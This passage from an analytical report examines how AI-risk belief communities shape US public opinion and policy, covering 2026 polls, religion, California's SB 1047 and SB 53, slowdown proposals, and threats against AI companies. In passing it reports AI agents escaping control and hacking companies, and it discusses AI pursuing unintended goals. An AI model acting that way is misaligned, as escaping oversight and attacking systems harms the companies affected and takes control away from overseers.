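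To choose between them, she needs other evidence. For extinction, she needs evidence on questions including whether AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, whether engineers can correct them, and whether a misbehaving system could overpower everyone. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to control an automated researcher. METR's estimate of speed doesn't establish this, though it may be true. For salvation, she needs biological evidence that aging is reversible and a philosophical argument that a copy of a dead person would be that person.

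A good forecasting record doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of questions either. Kokotajlo was right about much of the early 2020s, so his next forecast about coding deserves attention. His record is much weaker evidence for his claim that a superintelligence would be hostile, because that claim can't be tested yet.

The successionists' claim is the furthest from anything METR measures. A model that could do a year of skilled work in an afternoon would be useful and perhaps dangerous, but this ability would not show that the model was conscious or that people owed it their place in the world.

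## Effects on public opinion and policy

Most Americans now share the rationalists' view that AI is developing too fast, though few have read METR's measurements or the posts on LessWrong. The rationalists did not necessarily persuade them, since people can also come to this view because they fear for their jobs or have read that AI agents have hacked several companies.

### What the polls measured

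Two polls taken seven months apart asked about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the earlier poll, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the later one, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. CBS News (2026) asked about jobs, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers human survival.

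| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| CBS News | May 13–15, 2026; 2,064 US adults | Will AI increase, decrease or not affect the number of US jobs? | Decrease 65%, increase 18%, no effect 17% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
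| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |

The 73 percent total on the survival question is a poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). Other September polls used stronger language. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*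 (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most respondents took the possibility seriously.

More Americans want to slow AI than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same preference, along with optimism about what AI might do for science. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reports that 64 percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its question was hard to disagree with because it didn't mention the possible downsides of waiting.

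The parties differ less on AI than on most issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 39 percent of all adults trusted neither party to handle it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 worried more than people over 60.

The poll figures on speed barely changed between February and September 2026, although in those months OpenAI's agents escaped, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Pew's "not sure" option makes the two polls hard to compare, but excluding those answers would put its figure at 75 percent, which shows no sign of a rise. Quinnipiac's results are easier to compare because it repeated a question. In March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in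 their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent. Fear of extinction may still have grown over the summer, but most of the broader decline in opinion of AI had happened by then.

### Religious belief and attitudes to AI

Religious Americans seem somewhat warier of AI than others. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in which practicing Christians were more skeptical than the general public. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,200 people who attend services at least monthly. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 61 percent of them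 were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The share was 67 percent among those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent among the rest. However, churchgoers who dislike computer-written sermons may have no opinion about superintelligence.

*God or the Machine* (2026) found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The belief that God created humans in his image and objections to "playing God" may both help explain this pattern. One of the paper's two studies asked 411 religious Americans about these views. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites similar results from Polish university students.

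*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public and AI researchers about machines that could have experiences of their own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. Religion apparently affects these views differently depending on a person's knowledge or occupation.

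AI may also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction. If AI weakens some people's faith, those who remain devout may be the ones who liked AI least to begin with.

People's beliefs about the end of the world may matter more than whether they are religious. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risks from technology, war and other threats, and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought God controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Yudkowsky's readers would belong to the first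 group. Some evangelicals belong to the second, though not Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, the pastors who warned President Trump about uncontrollable machines.

A widely reported finding on religion and AI has not held up. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments in which people who had been thinking about God became more willing to accept AI recommendations. Moore and colleagues repeated several of these experiments in 2024 and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.03, according to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

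### Do apocalyptic messages change minds?

Critics such as Gebru and Torres say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none.

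The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher throughout. In one of the three experiments, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment a few weeks later found no such effect. The study is good evidence that, over a few minutes, catastrophe headlines don't distract ordinary readers from present harms. It can't show the effects of years of coverage, or whether legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money, are as able to attend to both.

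Only one study seems to link a belief community directly to a change in opinion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded.

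Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. This fits Field's finding that a short passage didn't clearly change the minds of people who work in machine learning.

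The talk probably did change some newcomers' views, at least briefly. But the study had no comparison group and no follow-up a month later, and people may answer differently when they have just spent an hour with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already unusually worried. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. A hundred talks of this size would reach about one American adult in 15,000. Books, podcasts and newspapers reach far more people with the message, but nobody has traced their effect on national polls.

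### Money for policy and politics

Belief communities can influence policy without persuading the public if they can reach the people who write laws. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises the government on AI. In 2022 the funder set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, *Politico* reported in 2023. *Politico* also reported that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023, and that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

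The order made developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Few voters had heard of such thresholds, but people in AI safety had been proposing them for some time, so the requirement is fairly strong evidence that they influenced the content of policy. That influence was short-lived, since Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Horizon says it doesn't tell its fellows what to recommend, but a funder can still affect advice by choosing which specialists Congress can get for free.

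The accelerationists' money came later and went to elections. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths a form of murder. In August 2025 his investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, among others, launched a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, which is more than the three Open Philanthropy grants combined. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

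In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival of Leading the Future. Public First Action's leaders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who had told Faggella's successionists that AI could remain a tool. Leading the Future campaigns on jobs, competition with China and the difficulty of complying with fifty different state laws. These themes don't depend on effective accelerationism's cosmic doctrine.

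Religious leaders have mostly lent their names to public appeals. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also signed it. Pope Leo's encyclical and the letter from Moore and Rodriguez made related appeals. None of these has visibly changed federal policy, though they make it harder to portray concern about superintelligence as limited to atheists in Berkeley.

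### California's SB 1047

The clearest contest between these groups was over a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

1. write a safety plan and follow it
2. be able to shut the model down
3. take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
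4. hire outside auditors from 2026.

The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5 million. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. They argued that it would only require companies to do the testing for catastrophic risks that they had already promised.

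Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules about national security and that state rules could drive talent out of California. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses rather than the underlying technology, since an electric motor can power a blender or a bomb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that the bill would hurt universities and small companies.

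Li's objection was weak on direct costs, because hardly any university or start-up could spend $100 million training one model. But many of them build on models that Meta gives away. Meta can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer or control how that person modifies it, so under the bill it might have stopped releasing its best models. Wiener amended the bill to exempt copies outside a developer's control from the shutdown rule. He also removed a planned state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it.

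Stated beliefs about AI did not reliably predict who supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it despite Sam Altman's early warnings about extinction. Even Anthropic first asked for changes and then wrote only that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his own company. Commercial interest predicts the positions of Google, Meta and OpenAI better than their leaders' fears do, but it does not predict Musk's. Opponents also questioned the commercial interests of the bill's supporters. They pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might sell safety testing, and he gave up his stake.

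The bill passed by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown rule and duty of reasonable care.

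### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By 2026 many AI company employees were asking for more than SB 1047 had contained. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone who thinks a company would gain nothing by stopping alone can consistently ask a government to slow all of them together, despite critics who wondered why the signers didn't just stop working on it. The letter is still weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's resignation.

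Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

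According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep competitors out. That is a fair worry about the assessments and evaluators, because Anthropic can afford them more easily than a start-up can. It applies less to the waiting period, because the leading company has the most to lose from a three-month pause, particularly if its Chinese rivals don't have to pause. Similarly, Fortune reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plan benefits Anthropic.

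Some of the people who had campaigned for SB 1047 didn't trust Amodei either. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

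People ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included Max Tegmark, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will cause extinction. Someone who fears superintelligence may sign because Anthropic is building it, and an accelerationist because Anthropic wants to regulate everyone else. The statement attracted such different people because it made a claim about one company's conduct and left open what anyone should do about AI. It put pressure on Anthropic before its IPO, but the signers would probably disagree about almost any AI bill.

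### "Cult" and "religion" as political labels

Opponents of AI regulation have used religious labels since the subject first reached Congress. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "'AI risk' has developed into a cult". He also compared supporters of regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, the believers who wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and the criminals who profited from the ban. During the fight over SB 1047, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the bill on "delusional think-tanks". *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in *The Washington Post* who said that claims about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

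Critics on the left also use religious language about the AI companies. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) writes that dangerous ideologies are driving efforts to build a "Digital God", and cites a *New York Times* profile that describes Amodei enthusing to a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Torres is setting up an institute to brief newly elected progressives in Congress about these ideologies. Open Philanthropy used a similar method when it funded an institute at Georgetown. On the religious right, Peter Thiel has called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

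These labels are useful in politics because they distract from the argument. A senator who hears that a witness belongs to a cult has a reason not to follow the witness's argument about computer security. Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition is more informative than the word "cult" because it at least separates sincere believers from people with something to sell, so anyone can check who profits. His own firm invests in AI, so by that test its motives are as open to question as those of the companies he criticizes. Nobody seems to have measured whether the labels sway voters or legislators, but the survey in which more than a quarter of respondents disliked a made-up cult suggests that they might.

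### Threats and violence

Besides the Zizian cases, a few people who cited the danger of AI have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat that police linked to a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous.

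In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" from AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, condemned the attack. It confirmed that he had joined its public chat server but said he had no role in the organization.

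Some commentators blamed Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, much as they enforce other treaties, and he has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals. He usually argues that such violence wouldn't work because other companies would carry on and the public would turn against the cause. This is true, but a flat moral rule against violence is a stronger safeguard, because a desperate person may decide that this time violence would work. Campaigners who say that everyone will soon die therefore have a particular reason to state the moral rule as well.

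Fear of AI is a very poor predictor of violence. If 38 percent of American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is about 100 million people, while only a handful of attackers are known.

### Jobs, incidents and commercial interest

Worry about jobs is probably the main rival explanation for the public's unease about AI. In March 2026, months before the most dramatic incidents, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his biggest worry was losing his work to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned the film *Terminator* on the subject of human extinction. Science fiction had spread the idea of murderous machines long before MIRI existed, so people who fear extinction did not necessarily get the idea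 from rationalists.

The case that these communities influenced policy is stronger than the case that they influenced public opinion, because policy proposals don't match the public's priorities. About eight in ten Americans think the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. SB 1047, SB 53 and Amodei's plan all deal with catastrophes, and none of them protects jobs. If lawmakers had only been responding to voters, more of these proposals would probably have dealt with work. AI companies' own safety rules show a similar gap. Silva and Oduro note that these rules mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that only NVIDIA's and Cohere's deal with discrimination.

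Commercial interest could explain part of this mismatch, since a company may prefer safety tests to paying the workers it displaces. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, or why anyone had drafted such rules before the public demanded them. The rationalists and effective altruists had spent years working out what to ask for, and they had proposals and trained staff ready when ChatGPT, and later the escaped agents, made politicians want to act on AI.

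Communities that warn about AGI have had much less success at slowing its development. Visible progress in AI gave their warnings credibility, but it also raised the value of being first. In 2026, Trump gave AI company leaders essentially the same answer Vernor Vinge had given in 1993, that whoever holds back will lose to a rival.
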